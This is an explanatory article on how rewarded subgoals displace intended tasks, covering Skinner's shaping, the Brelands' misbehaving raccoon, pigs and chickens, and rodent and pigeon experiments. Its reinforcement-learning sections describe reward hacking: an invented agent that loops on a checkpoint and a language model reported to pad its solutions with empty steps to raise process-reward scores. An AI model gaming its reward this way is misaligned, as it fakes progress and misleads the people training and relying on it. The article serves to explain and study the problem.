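# When rewarded subgoals displace the intended task in trained animals and AI systems

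## Shaping and subgoal rewards: the terms and the question

In shaping, a trainer rewards successive approximations to a behaviour until the learner produces the behaviour itself. The term comes from animal training. In machine learning, it usually means adding rewards for progress to the reward for finishing a task. Trainers in both fields rely on shaping because it often works, but sometimes the learner ends up performing one of the steps, or something that developed from a step, instead of the task.

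Two such failures look alike but differ in whether the behavior increased the reward. *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (Breland and Breland, 1961) describes a raccoon that earned food by dropping coins into a box but would not let go of the coins, which delayed its food or lost it the food altogether. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes a language model that was trained on mathematics problems with a score for each step of its reasoning. The model padded its solutions with empty steps, which raised its total score.

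### Why trainers reward steps

A trainer can reward only what the learner does, and a difficult behaviour may never occur by chance. The American psychologist B. F. Skinner ran into this problem in 1943, when he and two graduate students, Keller Breland and Norman Guttman, tried to teach a pigeon to bowl by swiping a wooden ball down a toy alley with its beak. They waited a long time for a swipe to reward, but none came. They then decided to reward anything that resembled a swipe even slightly, perhaps at first only a look at the ball, and then to reward closer and closer versions. Within minutes the pigeon was bouncing the ball off the walls of the box.

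Peterson (2001) argues in *The World's First Look at Shaping* that nobody in Skinner's circle had shaped an animal by hand before that day. In the earlier experiments, the apparatus delivered the food. Skinner wrote in 1937 as though he had hand-shaped rats to press a lever, but some forty years later he admitted that he had not, though he "was sure it could be done". According to Skinner in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Cumulative Record. Chapter 11* (2022), the pigeon so impressed Breland that he gave up a promising career in psychology to train animals commercially. The raccoon was one of the animals trained in that business.

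Designers of learning programs have the same difficulty and call it sparse reward. Suppose a program gets one point for escaping from a maze and nothing otherwise. If it starts by moving at random and never gets out, every attempt scores zero, so the scores don't show which attempts came close. A language model that fails every attempt at a hard problem has the same problem. Points for reaching a certain corridor, or for a correct line of algebra, let the program learn from attempts that get only partway.

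### Shaping, chaining and conditioned reinforcers

Skinner's 1951 *Scientific American* article, *How to Teach Animals*, described the procedure for readers to try at home. Peterson credits the article with the first printed use of the word "shaping". In one exercise, the trainer teaches a dog to touch the handle of a low cupboard with its nose. The trainer first rewards any movement, then only turns towards the cupboard, then only steps that bring the dog nearer, and finally only movements that bring its nose close to the handle. Skinner wrote that even a beginner would need five minutes or less.

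Each time the trainer raises the standard, the previous step is no longer rewarded. A dog that merely faces the cupboard gets food early in the session but not later. Skinner warned against raising the standard too fast, since a dog that goes too long without reward may lose the facing response as well, and the trainer must then reteach it. Still, the rewards for partial success are meant to be temporary. In many machine-learning schemes called shaping, the designer instead writes the extra rewards into the program at the start, and the learner keeps receiving them after it has mastered the step.

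People also shape behaviour without intending to. Skinner's example is a busy mother who answers her child only when it raises its voice. She gets used to the new volume, then answers only louder calls, and ends up training the child to shout.

Skinner held that a delay of even one second destroys much of a reward's effect, and no trainer can get food to a dog that fast. His solution was the conditioned reinforcer, a signal or object that gains value because the animal has met it together with food. He recommended a clicking toy called a cricket. The trainer sounds it, tosses a scrap of food, waits half a minute and repeats, until the dog turns at the sound and goes straight to the place where food arrives. The trainer can then click at the exact movement he wants and give the food immediately afterward. Peterson reports that for a magazine demonstration in 1952, Skinner used the photographer's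 flash instead of the clicker and in twenty minutes had a Dalmatian called Agnes running up a wall.

The click is rewarding only because food follows it, whereas an extra reward in a computer program is a number added to the learner's total whether or not anything follows.

Shaping produces a single act. To build a longer performance, trainers use chaining, in which they link trained steps so that each leads to the next, with the main reward at the end. The laboratory version is called a chained schedule, which the glossary of an Oxford University Press textbook on learning defines as two or more reinforcement schedules that the animal must complete in sequence, each with its own signal. Skinner's home version used a toy piano. The trainer shapes a peck at one key, then rewards only a completed pair of notes, then adds more. Pigeons, chickens, small dogs and cats have learned tunes of four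 or five notes this way.

It is often easier to train a chain of behaviors starting from the last step. Breland and Breland taught chickens to deliver toy capsules to onlookers by starting with a stationary capsule, which the bird had to peck off the end of a slide for food. Once the bird pecked reliably, they added the earlier step, pulling a loop that released a capsule onto the slide, so that the new step led directly to one that already earned food. On the usual account, the capsule's arrival also works rather like a click, rewarding the pull of the loop because food has followed capsules before. Objects in the middle of a chain can therefore become rewarding themselves, which is useful to the trainer as long as the animal passes them along.

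Zoos still use shaping. *Training Petting Zoo Sheep to Act Like Petting Zoo Sheep* lists examples that include drawing blood from grizzly bears and getting antelope to walk into crates.

### Reward and return in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns from rewards, much as the dog does. The program, or agent, acts in an environment such as a game, a simulated body or a mathematics problem. At each step it observes the current situation, or state, and chooses an action. The environment then returns a new state and a number, the reward. The agent chooses according to its policy, which gives the probability of each possible action in every state. Training adjusts the policy so that actions that led to more reward become more likely.

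"More reward" means more over the long run. The quantity that the agent learns to maximise is the return, the total reward collected from a given moment onwards, usually with later rewards counting for less:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \cdots = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{t+k+1}$$

Here $R_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows the action at time $t$, and $\gamma$ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0$ only the next reward counts, and later rewards count for more as $\gamma$ approaches 1. Discounting also keeps the sum finite in tasks that never end. For example, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 20 when $\gamma = 0.95$. If a task has a last step, as a written solution does, designers can set $\gamma$ to 1 and add up the rewards.

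An invented example shows how extra rewards can go wrong under this formula. Let $\gamma$ be 0.95, and suppose finishing the task earns 10 points on the twentieth step and ends the episode. The designer adds 1 point for reaching a checkpoint, which the agent can do on its second step. Going straight to the finish is then worth about 4.7 discounted points, 0.95 for the checkpoint and 3.77 for the finish. But if the agent can step off the checkpoint and back on again, it can collect a point every two steps. Doing that forever is worth about 9.7 discounted points, so an agent that learns well will never finish the task.

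The learning works correctly in that case, and the designer can fix the problem by changing the rewards. If the checkpoint gives points only once, finishing is easily the higher-scoring choice. If the checkpoint reward stays the same, finishing becomes the higher-scoring choice once its own reward exceeds about 23 points.

### Outcome, subgoal and process rewards

The intended task is what the trainer wants done, which can differ from what earns reward. An outcome reward depends only on whether the finished task succeeded, such as whether the game was won or the final answer was correct. A subgoal reward is given for an intermediate step or state, in addition to the reward for finishing. In chess, a point for winning is an outcome reward and a point for each captured piece is a subgoal reward. A program that receives both might learn to capture pieces even when doing so loses the game.

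When the learner is a language model and the payments go to the separate steps of its reasoning or actions, they are process rewards. They usually come from a process reward model (PRM), a second model that scores each step. Its training data consist of partial solutions with a label for each step, which come either from human annotators or from an automatic procedure. Gao and colleagues write the combined objective in a form that comes down to this, once one leaves out a term that holds the model close to its starting point:

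$$\text{Correct}(q,s) + \alpha \sum_{k=1}^{K} r(q, p^{(k)})$$

The first term is 1 if solution $s$ answers question $q$ correctly and 0 otherwise. In the second term, $p^{(k)}$ is the solution up to its $k$-th step, $r$ is the PRM's score at that point, and $\alpha$ sets how much the step scores count relative to the correctness term. The model controls how many steps it writes, so if useless steps score above zero, the sum can grow without limit.

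Here, "outcome reward" means a reward for actual success. Gao and colleagues instead use the term for a trained model's estimate of whether the answer is right, and call the check on the final answer a "success reward."

A PRM can also pick the best of several solutions written by a language model, without training that model. *A Survey of Test Time Scaling for Reasoning* (2025) reports that process rewards show clearer gains in this use than in reinforcement learning. Part of the reason may be that picking among solutions doesn't change the model. In training, the scores shape the model's later solutions, so it can learn to exploit any weakness in the scoring.

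### Paid and unpaid displacement

Displacement occurs when the learner performs a rewarded step, or behaviour that grew out of it, in a way that interferes with the intended task. Superfluous behaviour that doesn't interfere, such as a dog wagging its tail on the way to the cupboard, doesn't count as displacement.

In paid displacement, the substitute behaviour earns the learner more reward than doing the task would. The agent on the checkpoint and the model that padded its solutions are both examples. Paid displacement is one kind of reward hacking, which means earning high reward in a way the designer did not intend. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes reward hacking in training as a model learning to satisfy the reward model or human evaluators instead of following the true task goal.

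In unpaid displacement, the behaviour continues even though the learner loses reward by it. Breland and Breland wrote that the raccoon's coin-rubbing grew worse "in spite of nonreinforcement". This is unexpected on Skinner's principles. Before teaching the dog another trick, Skinner tells the reader to get rid of the cupboard trick by withholding food until the dog abandons it, and he assumes that the dog will.

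The two kinds of displacement call for different remedies. When the rewards favour the subgoal over the task, a designer can in principle fix the problem by changing the rewards, though it may take several tries to avoid creating a new loophole. When the rewards already favour the task, increasing its reward may do nothing. The trainer then has to look for another cause, which may be an instinct, a habit left over from an earlier stage of training, or the learner never having tried the better course. This last cause is a real possibility in software because reinforcement learning weakens a less rewarded behaviour only if the agent sometimes tries the alternatives.

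Displacement counts as "rewarded" here only if the trainer supplies the reward, whether as food delivered or a number computed. This covers every case for a program, because the designer can read off every reward that entered the calculation. An animal, however, may find rubbing or chewing an object rewarding in itself, so displacement that looks unrewarded to the trainer may be rewarded from a source the trainer does not control. In practice this makes little difference, since changing the food may not stop the behavior in either case, but calling displacement "unrewarded" doesn't settle what motivates the animal.

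### Four questions for each case

1. What exactly did the trainer reward? The answer is often narrower or stranger than the trainer supposed. Skinner taped stripes to the wall to judge how high Agnes was lifting her head, and Peterson suspects from the photographs that she learned to jump at the stripes.

2. Did the substitute behaviour pay more than the task? For a program this is a matter of adding up returns, as with the checkpoint. For an animal it means comparing how much food each behaviour brought in and how quickly. A substitute that pays something, but less than the task, does not count as paid displacement.

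3. Did the behaviour persist when it stopped paying? Most learned behaviour outlasts its reward for a while, so a few unrewarded repetitions prove little. Persistence over weeks, or a behaviour that gets stronger without pay, is much better evidence that something other than the reward maintains it. In many of the computer cases nobody ran this test: the designers changed the reward, trained a new agent from scratch and moved on.

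4. What removed it? A trainer might alter the payments, take away the object that the animal fixes on, rearrange the task, or give up. If the behaviour disappears after a change in payments alone, that is good evidence that the payments were sustaining it. When a trainer changes the payments and the surroundings at the same time, the result is harder to read.

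## The Brelands' raccoon, pigs and chickens

Keller Breland and his wife Marian, who had both studied under Skinner, founded the animal-training company Animal Behavior Enterprises in 1947. In 1951 they reported that laboratory conditioning methods worked well outside the laboratory. They opened a theme park, the IQ Zoo, in 1955, but did most of their projects elsewhere, for the military, fairs, parks and businesses (Bihm, Gillaspy and Abbott, 2010, *More Misbehavior of Organisms*). By 1961 they had trained over 6,000 animals of 38 species, including reindeer, cockatoos and whales. That year they published a four-page paper, *The Misbehavior of Organisms*, about what had gone wrong. Its title plays on *The Behavior of Organisms*, Skinner's 1938 book.

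The paper describes five failures in some detail. Two involve coins, and the other three involve chickens.

### The raccoon and the pigs

The trainers wanted a raccoon to put money into a piggy bank for a display. They first fed him for picking up a single coin, which he learned easily. Then they introduced a small metal box and fed him only when he dropped the coin into it. He rubbed the coin against the inside of the box, pulled it back out and clutched it for several seconds, but eventually he let go and got his food.

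In the last stage, the raccoon had to deposit two coins for each feeding. He spent seconds or sometimes minutes rubbing the coins together and dipping them into the box without releasing them. The rubbing kept getting worse, and Breland and Breland concluded that the display was not feasible.

The pigs had a similar task, carrying large wooden coins to a bank. The trainers started with one coin close to the bank, then moved the coins several feet away and required four or five for each feeding. At first a pig would run for a coin, carry it neatly to the bank and run back for the next. After some weeks or months it slowed down. It still often ran eagerly to the coin, but on the way back it dropped it, pushed it along the ground with its snout (rooting), picked it up, tossed it in the air and rooted it again. In the end a pig needed about 10 minutes to move four coins roughly 6 feet, so at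 four coins per feeding it could get about six feedings an hour.

The trainers made the pigs much hungrier, because the obvious explanation for their slowness was that they weren't hungry enough. The rooting continued and grew stronger, until a pig was working too slowly to earn enough food for the day. Breland and Breland concluded that hunger intensifies the effect. Their observations show that greater hunger didn't stop the rooting, but they don't quite establish that it made the rooting worse, because the rooting was already getting worse every day and might have continued to do so at the old level of hunger.

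It is unclear how many pigs did this. Breland and Breland wrote that the problem appeared "in pig after pig". *Evolutionary Influences*, a University of Central Arkansas teaching page about the IQ Zoo, attributes it to "some of the pigs", and neither source gives a count.

### The capsule and baseball chickens

The chickens that delivered toy capsules learned the last step of the task first. In the full sequence, a light came on, the chicken pulled a loop, and a capsule rolled down a 16-inch slide. The chicken then pecked the capsule straight out to the customer, which took one or two pecks, and received food.

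Most chickens learned this quickly, but about 20% failed. After pecking a few capsules off the slide, these birds began to grab the capsules, drag them backwards into the cage and pound them on the floor. They got no reward for capsules they dragged into the cage, yet some birds pulled in more than half of all the capsules they received.

The trouble almost always began when the capsules started to roll. The birds had not tried to seize the stationary capsules used early in training, so movement is a plausible cause. But the trainers introduced the rolling capsule and the loop at the same stage, so the longer chain of actions might also have mattered.

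Another group of chickens played a kind of baseball. A chicken in a 4-foot cage beside a miniature field pulled a loop that swung a bat. If the ball got past the toy players and hit the back fence, a feeder at the far end of the cage delivered food, and the chicken ran to eat it. This worked until the trainers took the cage away to photograph the act. Well-trained birds then jumped onto the field as soon as the ball moved, chased it, knocked it to the floor and pecked it in every direction. They had never been able to reach the ball before, and chasing it had never brought them food. The trainers had to put the cage back.

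### The dancing chicken and superstition

In another demonstration, the trainers wanted a chicken simply to stand on a platform for 12 to 15 seconds. More than half of the birds scratched vigorously at the platform, and they scratched more persistently as the trainers lengthened the wait. Another quarter or so developed other habits, such as pecking at spots.

The trainers kept the scratching and built an exhibit around it. A bantam chicken walked out of a compartment, pulled a loop that started a four-note tune, stepped onto a disc and scratched round and round until the feeder operated 15 seconds later. It looked to the audience as if the chicken had turned on a jukebox and was dancing. A bird scratched twice a second and might make over 10,000 scratches in a three-hour working day.

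To get food, the chicken only had to keep its weight on the disc for 15 seconds. Its scratching spoiled the original demonstration but didn't change when the food came. The dancing chicken is therefore a weaker case than the others, and Breland and Breland granted that Skinner could explain it as "superstition".

Skinner had introduced that idea in a 1948 experiment with pigeons. In the version he described in *Contingencies of Reinforcement* (1969), a machine feeds a hungry pigeon every twenty seconds, regardless of what the bird is doing. Whatever movement the pigeon is making when food arrives becomes more frequent, so the next delivery is more likely to coincide with it, and the bird soon develops a ritual. *Bridging the gap between laboratory and applied research on response‐independent schedules* gives turning counterclockwise, tossing the head and stepping from side to side as examples.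 Skinner pointed out that almost every pigeon had its own ritual, which suggested that chance had selected the movements.

The platform chickens fit this explanation less well than Breland and Breland allowed. More than half of them developed the same movement, which would not be expected if the rewarded movement were a matter of chance. A defender of Skinner could answer that chickens scratch a great deal anyway, so food is likely to arrive while they are scratching. Staddon and Simmelhag (1971) repeated Skinner's experiment and suggested that, even in pigeons, some of the behaviour he had called superstitious might have causes other than accidental reward. They cited the Brelands' animals as evidence that behaviour closely linked to food can disrupt a well-learned act.

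Superstition is a much poorer explanation for the chickens that dragged capsules into the cage. Skinner's pigeons got food at regular intervals whatever they did, but a chicken lost the food for each capsule it dragged in, so no food delivery coincided with the dragging.

### What the trainers had paid for

The trainers rewarded the raccoon for handling the coin but never for rubbing it, so the common summary that they reinforced the wrong thing is only half right. In the first stage, he only had to pick up the coin, which was awkward preparation for a task that ended in letting go of it. Once the box was in place, he got food only after releasing the coin, so rubbing it delayed his meal.

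The displacement was therefore unrewarded, and the trainers had no loophole in the rewards to close, because doing the task was already the fastest way to get food. The same was true for the pigs. Breland and Breland stressed that these animals could eat at once if they performed the small act they had learned, but they stretched it out for minutes instead.

Could the clutching have been left over from the first stage, when holding a coin was enough? That may be part of the explanation for the raccoon. But a leftover habit should fade once it stops earning food, and the rubbing grew. The explanation also doesn't carry over to the other animals:

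- The pigs started with one coin near the bank, and the paper mentions no earlier stage in which merely holding a coin earned food.
- The capsule chickens had earned food for knocking capsules away from themselves, and they began dragging them in the opposite direction.
- The baseball chickens had earned food by pulling a loop and had never touched the ball.

Accidental reward is harder to rule out for the raccoon and the pigs than for the capsule chickens. A raccoon that rubbed his coin before dropping it was still fed, so food followed the rubbing without being caused by it. But the raccoon always released the coin between rubbing it and being fed, and according to Skinner even a one-second delay greatly weakens a reward. A raccoon learning from food alone should have come to release the coin sooner.

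### Instinctive drift

Breland and Breland noticed that the intruding behaviours all resembled how each species gets food in nature. Chickens scratch the ground before eating, and they hammer at seed pods and insects to break or kill them. Pigs root for food, and a raccoon's rubbing and "washing" may strip the shell from a crayfish. The Brelands named the effect instinctive drift and summarised it as "learned behavior drifts toward instinctive behavior". They meant that an animal with strong instinctive behaviours close to the trained response will move towards them as it keeps performing, even when this delays or loses its food.

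The Brelands thought two features were especially damaging to the conditioning theory of the time. The animals worked harder than they needed to, contrary to the "law of least effort", which says that an animal settles on the least laborious route to a reward. The animals also took longer to get food, which the Brelands considered worse for the theory.

Instinctive drift suggests what the intruding behaviour will look like, but "strong" and "close to" have no measure, so a trainer could not have used it to predict which acts would fail or how soon. Roughly four in five capsule chickens did the job properly, and presumably they had much the same instincts as those that failed. The contrast between learned and instinctive behaviour is also less sharp than the slogan implies. Pecking is itself a way chickens get food, so the failing birds had moved from one feeding movement to another.

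The paper briefly lists further failures, some of which fit the idea better than others. Porpoises and whales swallowed the balls and inner tubes they were supposed to manipulate, which looks like feeding. But hamsters stopped working after four or five rewards, and rabbits would not go to the feeder. Those animals did not drift into an older way of getting food.

Breland and Breland blamed the failures on three unstated assumptions that they believed behaviourists had made. The first was that an animal comes to the laboratory as a virtual blank slate. The baseball chickens are good evidence against this, since they attacked the ball the first time they could reach it.

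The second assumption was that differences between species don't matter. The coin tasks are the most useful comparison here because the raccoon and the pig had nearly the same task, but the raccoon rubbed the coins and the pig rooted them.

The third was that any response can be attached to any signal about equally easily. The Brelands had found it very difficult to train many species to make vocal sounds for food, and had trouble getting a cow to kick. They concluded that nobody can adequately predict or control a species' behaviour without knowing its instincts, evolutionary history and place in nature.

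### How far the evidence goes

The cases are anecdotes. Breland and Breland wrote that they chose their examples "more or less at random" from "a great number", so the examples are not a systematic sample. The figure of 6,000 animals describes their experience, but they did not report how many of those animals misbehaved, so it cannot be used to calculate a failure rate. They gave percentages for the chickens without the number of birds, gave no numbers for the pigs, and described a single raccoon.

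The Brelands also ran no controls. They did not train a second group of pigs with an object that pigs have no inclination to root, or time the early, clean deliveries to compare them with the later ones. They were running a business, so when an act failed, it made sense to try another. Still, the failures were large enough to see without statistics. A pig could take 10 minutes to deliver four coins, and the same trouble appeared in successive pigs, so one odd animal is an unlikely explanation. The anecdotes are good evidence that the effect exists but poor evidence about its cause, which psychologists later investigated in controlled experiments.

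### Skinner's reply

Skinner discussed the pigs and the capsule chickens in a 1966 article, reprinted in his 1969 book. He divided the causes of behaviour into phylogenic ones, which acted on the species as it evolved, and ontogenic ones, which act on the individual during its life. He called the Brelands' conclusion "plausible" and "not disturbing".

His one objection to the evidence was that the trainers had used only food as a reward, so they could not be sure that food was the reason the animals treated the coins and capsules like food. They could have tested this by training a thirsty pig with water as the reward. If it had rooted its coins just as much, the food-getting explanation would have been doubtful.

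Skinner also argued that learned behavior can intrude on instinctive behavior. During a project to train pigeons to guide missiles, he had rewarded a hungry pigeon with food for pecking at a target on a plastic disk, on a schedule that produced very rapid pecking. The pigeon started pecking at its food just as rapidly, too fast to take the grain into its mouth, and it began to starve. Skinner therefore saw no general rule that instinct overrides learning.

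Skinner's pigeon is a fair answer to the claim that instinct is the stronger force, though one pigeon is no better a sample than one raccoon. The pigeon kept pecking fast at grain even though this lost it food, much as the pigs kept rooting, but the pigeon's habit came from training. If Skinner described the bird correctly, a learner doesn't need an instinct to persist in behavior that loses it reward, since a strong enough trained habit may have the same effect.

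Skinner had a weaker answer to the complaint that conditioning theory had given the Brelands no warning. He wrote that shifts in what controls an animal's behaviour are common, and that on some reward schedules competing behaviour appears at predictable points. A trainer could not have used either remark to predict that a pig would start rooting its coins after several good weeks.

Elsewhere in the article he wrote that laboratory workers keep differences between species small by choosing signals that don't provoke disruptive reactions and responses that the animal can repeat quickly without tiring. These choices probably explain much of the disagreement. A pigeon in a laboratory box pecks a disk fixed to the wall, which it can't carry off or pound on the floor. But the Brelands gave their animals loose objects about the size of things the animals might eat or dig up.

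Writers disagree about whether behaviourists ever held the three assumptions. According to the University of Central Arkansas page, Skinner's early work seemed to imply that all animals start on an equal footing, though he later denied implying this. The psychologist David Palmer argues in a 2012 foreword to Skinner's book that the 1966 article should have ended the charge.

Recollections of Skinner's first reaction differ as well. Skinner recalled that when Keller Breland described the effect to the Harvard pigeon researchers in 1960, they "were impressed" and "far from 'disturbed'" (reproduced in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Upon Further Reflection. Chapter 11*, 2020). In a 2001 interview published by CattleDog Publishing, Marian (by then Marian Breland Bailey) said that many behaviour analysts thought the paper meant the Brelands were abandoning operant conditioning, the method of training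 by consequences, and that Skinner "took it that way himself at first. But we made up with him." Both memories could be accurate, since the 1960 audience heard a talk, while the quarrel was over a published paper that described a "clear and utter failure" of conditioning theory.

Bailey said that she and Keller had never meant to give up conditioning and had only wanted people to look at other animals again. The 1961 text partly supports her. It disclaims any intent to disparage conditioning techniques, but it criticises the theory behind them much more harshly than her later summary suggests. In the comment *Misbehavior* (Bailey and Bailey, 1993), she and her second husband, Robert, judged that the great majority of behaviour analysts had come to accept instinctive behaviour, perhaps under another name.

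### How the trainers got round it

Breland and Breland ended the ball-chasing by putting the cage back, dropped the raccoon's display, and changed the platform chickens' exhibit to suit the birds. They reported no remedy for the pigs or the capsule chickens. They did not report fixing any of the five failures by changing what they rewarded.

The company continued to train animals, and CattleDog Publishing puts the total at more than 15,000 animals from 140 species over 47 years. Many of its acts started from something the animal already did. According to the University of Central Arkansas page, one of the IQ Zoo's ducks played the guitar by dabbling at the strings the way ducks dabble for food.

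## Laboratory tests of why trained animals misbehave

In the Brelands' displays, the pigs and the raccoon had to handle a coin to get food, and the appearance of a coin was also a sign that food was coming. Either connection could have led the animals to rub and root the coins, and the Brelands could not tell which. In the 1970s, psychologists began to separate the two in experiments, mostly with rats and small balls.

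### Rats and ball bearings

Boakes, Poli, Lockwood and Goodall (1978) gave rats a version of the raccoon's task. Each rat had to deliver a ball bearing into a hole to get a reward, which was food for some rats and water for others. *Misbehavior in a Neural Network Model* (Burgos, 2015) reports that the rats chewed the balls and did other things the task did not require, so they took longer to deliver the balls and got their reward later.

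Boakes and colleagues attributed the chewing to Pavlovian conditioning, in which an animal learns that one event predicts another and starts responding to the first, as Pavlov's dogs did when they salivated at a signal for food. A trainer who feeds a rat for depositing a ball also unintentionally shows it the ball shortly before food. They proposed that the rat chews the ball because the ball predicts food, and that the chewing interferes with letting go.

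The water condition comes close to the test Skinner said was missing from the Brelands' work. Rats working for water delivered their balls moderately faster, but Boakes and colleagues had expected a bigger difference if the ball was simply standing in for the reward. They also found that rats took longer to deliver nylon balls than steel ones, perhaps simply because nylon is better to chew, although both predicted the reward equally well.

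Timberlake, Wahl and King (1982) separated the connection between the ball and food from the connection between touching the ball and food. In their first experiment, food followed the ball whether or not the rat touched it. The rats still gnawed, pawed, nosed and carried the ball, so a trainer doesn't have to reward contact to get this behaviour. In the fourth and fifth experiments, a rat had to touch the ball to get food, and it did much the same things, which again delayed the food. Arnet's biographical article *William Timberlake* describes the rats chasing the moving ball as if it were prey, then investigating and chewing it once they had caught it.

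This result also helps explain why the baseball chickens attacked the ball, since a rolling ball had come shortly before food throughout their training.

Other rodents behaved differently. Timberlake and Washburne (1989), in *Feeding ecology and laboratory predatory behavior toward live and artificial moving prey*, tested seven species, using laboratory-reared animals with almost no experience of live prey. They first dropped a cricket into the home cages of six animals of each species. Next, they rolled ball bearings past four other animals of each species, ten balls a day, in several phases. At first the animals got no food. In the next phase, food arrived as each ball left the box, whatever the animal did. Then the animal had to touch the ball to get food, and finally the food stopped for 14 days. The table gives the share of animals that killed the cricket and the share of balls touched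 near the end of each phase.

| Species | Killed the cricket | Ball alone | Food after every ball | Food only for touching | No more food |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasshopper mouse | 100% | 20% | 7.5% | 37.5% | 35% |
| California mouse | 100% | 15% | 10% | 52.5% | 37.5% |
| Deer mouse | 83% | 7.5% | 12.5% | 57.5% | 42.5% |
| White-footed mouse | 83% | 2.5% | 7.5% | 42.5% | 52.5% |
| Mongolian gerbil | 33% | 10% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
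| Egyptian spiny mouse | 33% | 0% | 2.5% | 7.5% | 0% |
| Hispid cotton rat | 0% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Pairing the ball with food did not make these animals handle it much more, but they did learn the connection. In six of the seven species, the animals had their heads at the food tray on more than half of the trials, up from a tenth or less. They used the ball as a signal to go and wait for food, as an efficient animal should. Timberlake and Washburne suggested that the balls came too close together to trigger hunting, or were too big and heavy to pass for prey.

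After being rewarded with food for contact, the four species that eat the most insects still touched the ball after two weeks without food rewards, far more often than they had at the start. The rewarded step had clearly continued after its reward stopped, but this isn't displacement, because the animals lost nothing by touching the ball at that point. Their handling of the ball also resembled hunting. Deer mice and white-footed mice approached it with squinted eyes and wrinkled noses and then pounced, as they did with crickets.

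The same reward had almost no effect on the three more herbivorous species. Timberlake and Washburne then tried shaping some of the animals to touch the ball. Two gerbils reached 30–40% contact, but the cotton rats and spiny mice showed no noticeable increase. With only four animals in each group, the percentages are rough, but the gap between the two sets of species is large enough to take seriously.

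### When a peck cancels the food

Some of this could still have been superstition in Skinner's sense, because the rats did eventually get food after chewing. To rule that out, an experimenter has to make sure that food never follows the unwanted behaviour.

The method grew out of a discovery about pigeons. Brown and Jenkins (1968) lit up a pecking key and then delivered grain, whether or not the bird pecked. *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis* (2026) recounts that 68 of the 70 pigeons pecked the key at least once within 160 trials, and most of them first did so between trials 20 and 40. Birds in control groups, where the light did not come before food, did not reliably peck. Psychologists call this autoshaping because the pigeon learns to peck without a trainer shaping the behavior.

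Still, some of those pecks happened just before grain arrived, so accidental reward might have kept them going. Williams and Williams (1969) removed that possibility with omission training, in which food followed the lit key unless the pigeon pecked it, which cancelled the food for that trial. The pigeons kept pecking, a result psychologists call negative automaintenance. It is a very clear case of displacement by an unrewarded behavior, since pecking never brings food and the bird can get every reward by leaving the key alone.

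*Accounting for Negative Automaintenance in Pigeons* (2014), which fits a computer model to these data, reports that only one pigeon in the first experiment collected more than 90% of the available food. The simulated versions of the other birds keep pecking across sessions and lose almost half of the 50 rewards available in each session.

Later writers disagree about how far omission training suppresses pecking. Timberlake (2001), in *Integrating niche-related and general process approaches in the study of learning*, wrote that withholding the food disrupts pecking "only tenuously and momentarily". Sanabria, Sitomer and Killeen argued the opposite in their 2006 paper *Negative Automaintenance Omission Training Is Effective*. Part of the disagreement is about what to compare. A pigeon may peck much less than it would if pecking did not affect the food, yet still peck often enough to lose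 a lot of it. The remaining pecking matters more for displacement, but the reduction shows that the consequences do affect the birds' behavior.

Misbehavior also depends on the apparatus. Timberlake notes that pigeons will peck a small lit key even when pecking loses them food, but they won't do this with a large key. They also learn more readily to peck a key marked with a grain-sized dot. Pecking at a target that size resembles how they eat.

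An ordinary trained response is easier to stop. In *The Role of the Rat Medial Prefrontal Cortex in Adapting to Changes* (2012), rats that had learned to press a lever for food were pressing it about 13 to 16 times a minute when the experimenters reversed the rule so that pressing prevented food. Rats with intact brains gradually learned to hold back. The comparison with pigeons is loose because the species and the procedure both differ, but it suggests that animals can learn to withhold a response that prevents food, and that the pigeons in Williams and Williams's experiment had difficulty because of the particular response they had to withhold.

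### Why a food signal draws feeding behaviour

The simplest version of the Pavlovian explanation is stimulus substitution, the idea that an animal comes to treat the signal as though it were the reward. Pigeons' behaviour fits this idea, since they make different kinds of contact with a key depending on whether it predicts food or water. But Timberlake and Grant (1975) found a counterexample when they used a live rat on a small platform as the signal for food. If the signal had replaced the food, the hungry rats should have gnawed or bitten the signal rat. Instead, they explored and sniffed it, which is how rats behave towards one another around food.

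Timberlake concluded that a food signal activates a set of feeding behaviours, and that the object then determines which of them the animal performs. A rat chases and chews a rolling ball that signals food, but sniffs another rat that signals food. On this account, the Brelands were right that the intruding behaviour comes from the animal's evolutionary history, but they left out learning. A raccoon has no instinct to rub coins in particular. It rubs them because it has learned that they come before food.

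Conditioned reinforcement therefore carries a risk when the reinforcer is an object. Pairing a coin or capsule with food makes an animal willing to work for it, but can also make the animal want to chew it. A click has the advantage that the animal can't hold it.

Some built-in tendencies are hard to reverse even when the food is in plain view. Hershberger (1986) built a "looking-glass" arrangement in which chicks had to run away from food to reach it, and they could not learn to. Köhler had described something similar in dogs with food on the far side of a fence. A dog released some way off ran round the fence and ate, but one released close to the fence ran straight at the food and did not get it.

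### Rats that go to the lever and rats that go to the tray

Some animals resist the signal. One of Williams and Williams's pigeons mostly left the key alone, and about four in five of the chickens in the capsule task performed it correctly.

Researchers usually study these differences in rats. A lever slides into the cage for a few seconds, and then a food pellet drops into a tray elsewhere in the cage, whether or not the rat has pressed the lever. The rats learn that the lever predicts food. When it appears, some rats, known as sign-trackers, go to the lever and nibble or press it, while others, known as goal-trackers, go to the tray.

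Flagel and colleagues (2011) compared two lines of rats bred for how actively they explored a new place. One line was mostly sign-trackers and the other mostly goal-trackers. The researchers measured dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in reward learning, in a brain region called the nucleus accumbens. As training went on, the burst of dopamine moved from the food to the lever in sign-trackers but not in goal-trackers, even though goal-trackers had learned to expect the food just as well. A drug that blocks dopamine prevented rats from learning to approach the lever but not from learning to approach the tray.

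Resistance to new rules seems to belong to lever-directed behaviour, which sign-trackers show more of, rather than to a separate kind of rat. *The Nature of Phenotypic Variation in Pavlovian Conditioning* (2018) reports experiments that changed the rules after training, for example by switching which of two levers came before food. Most rats both touched the lever and visited the food tray, so the experimenters could follow each behaviour separately. Tray visits adjusted to the new rules more readily than lever contact did, in both sign-trackers and goal-trackers.

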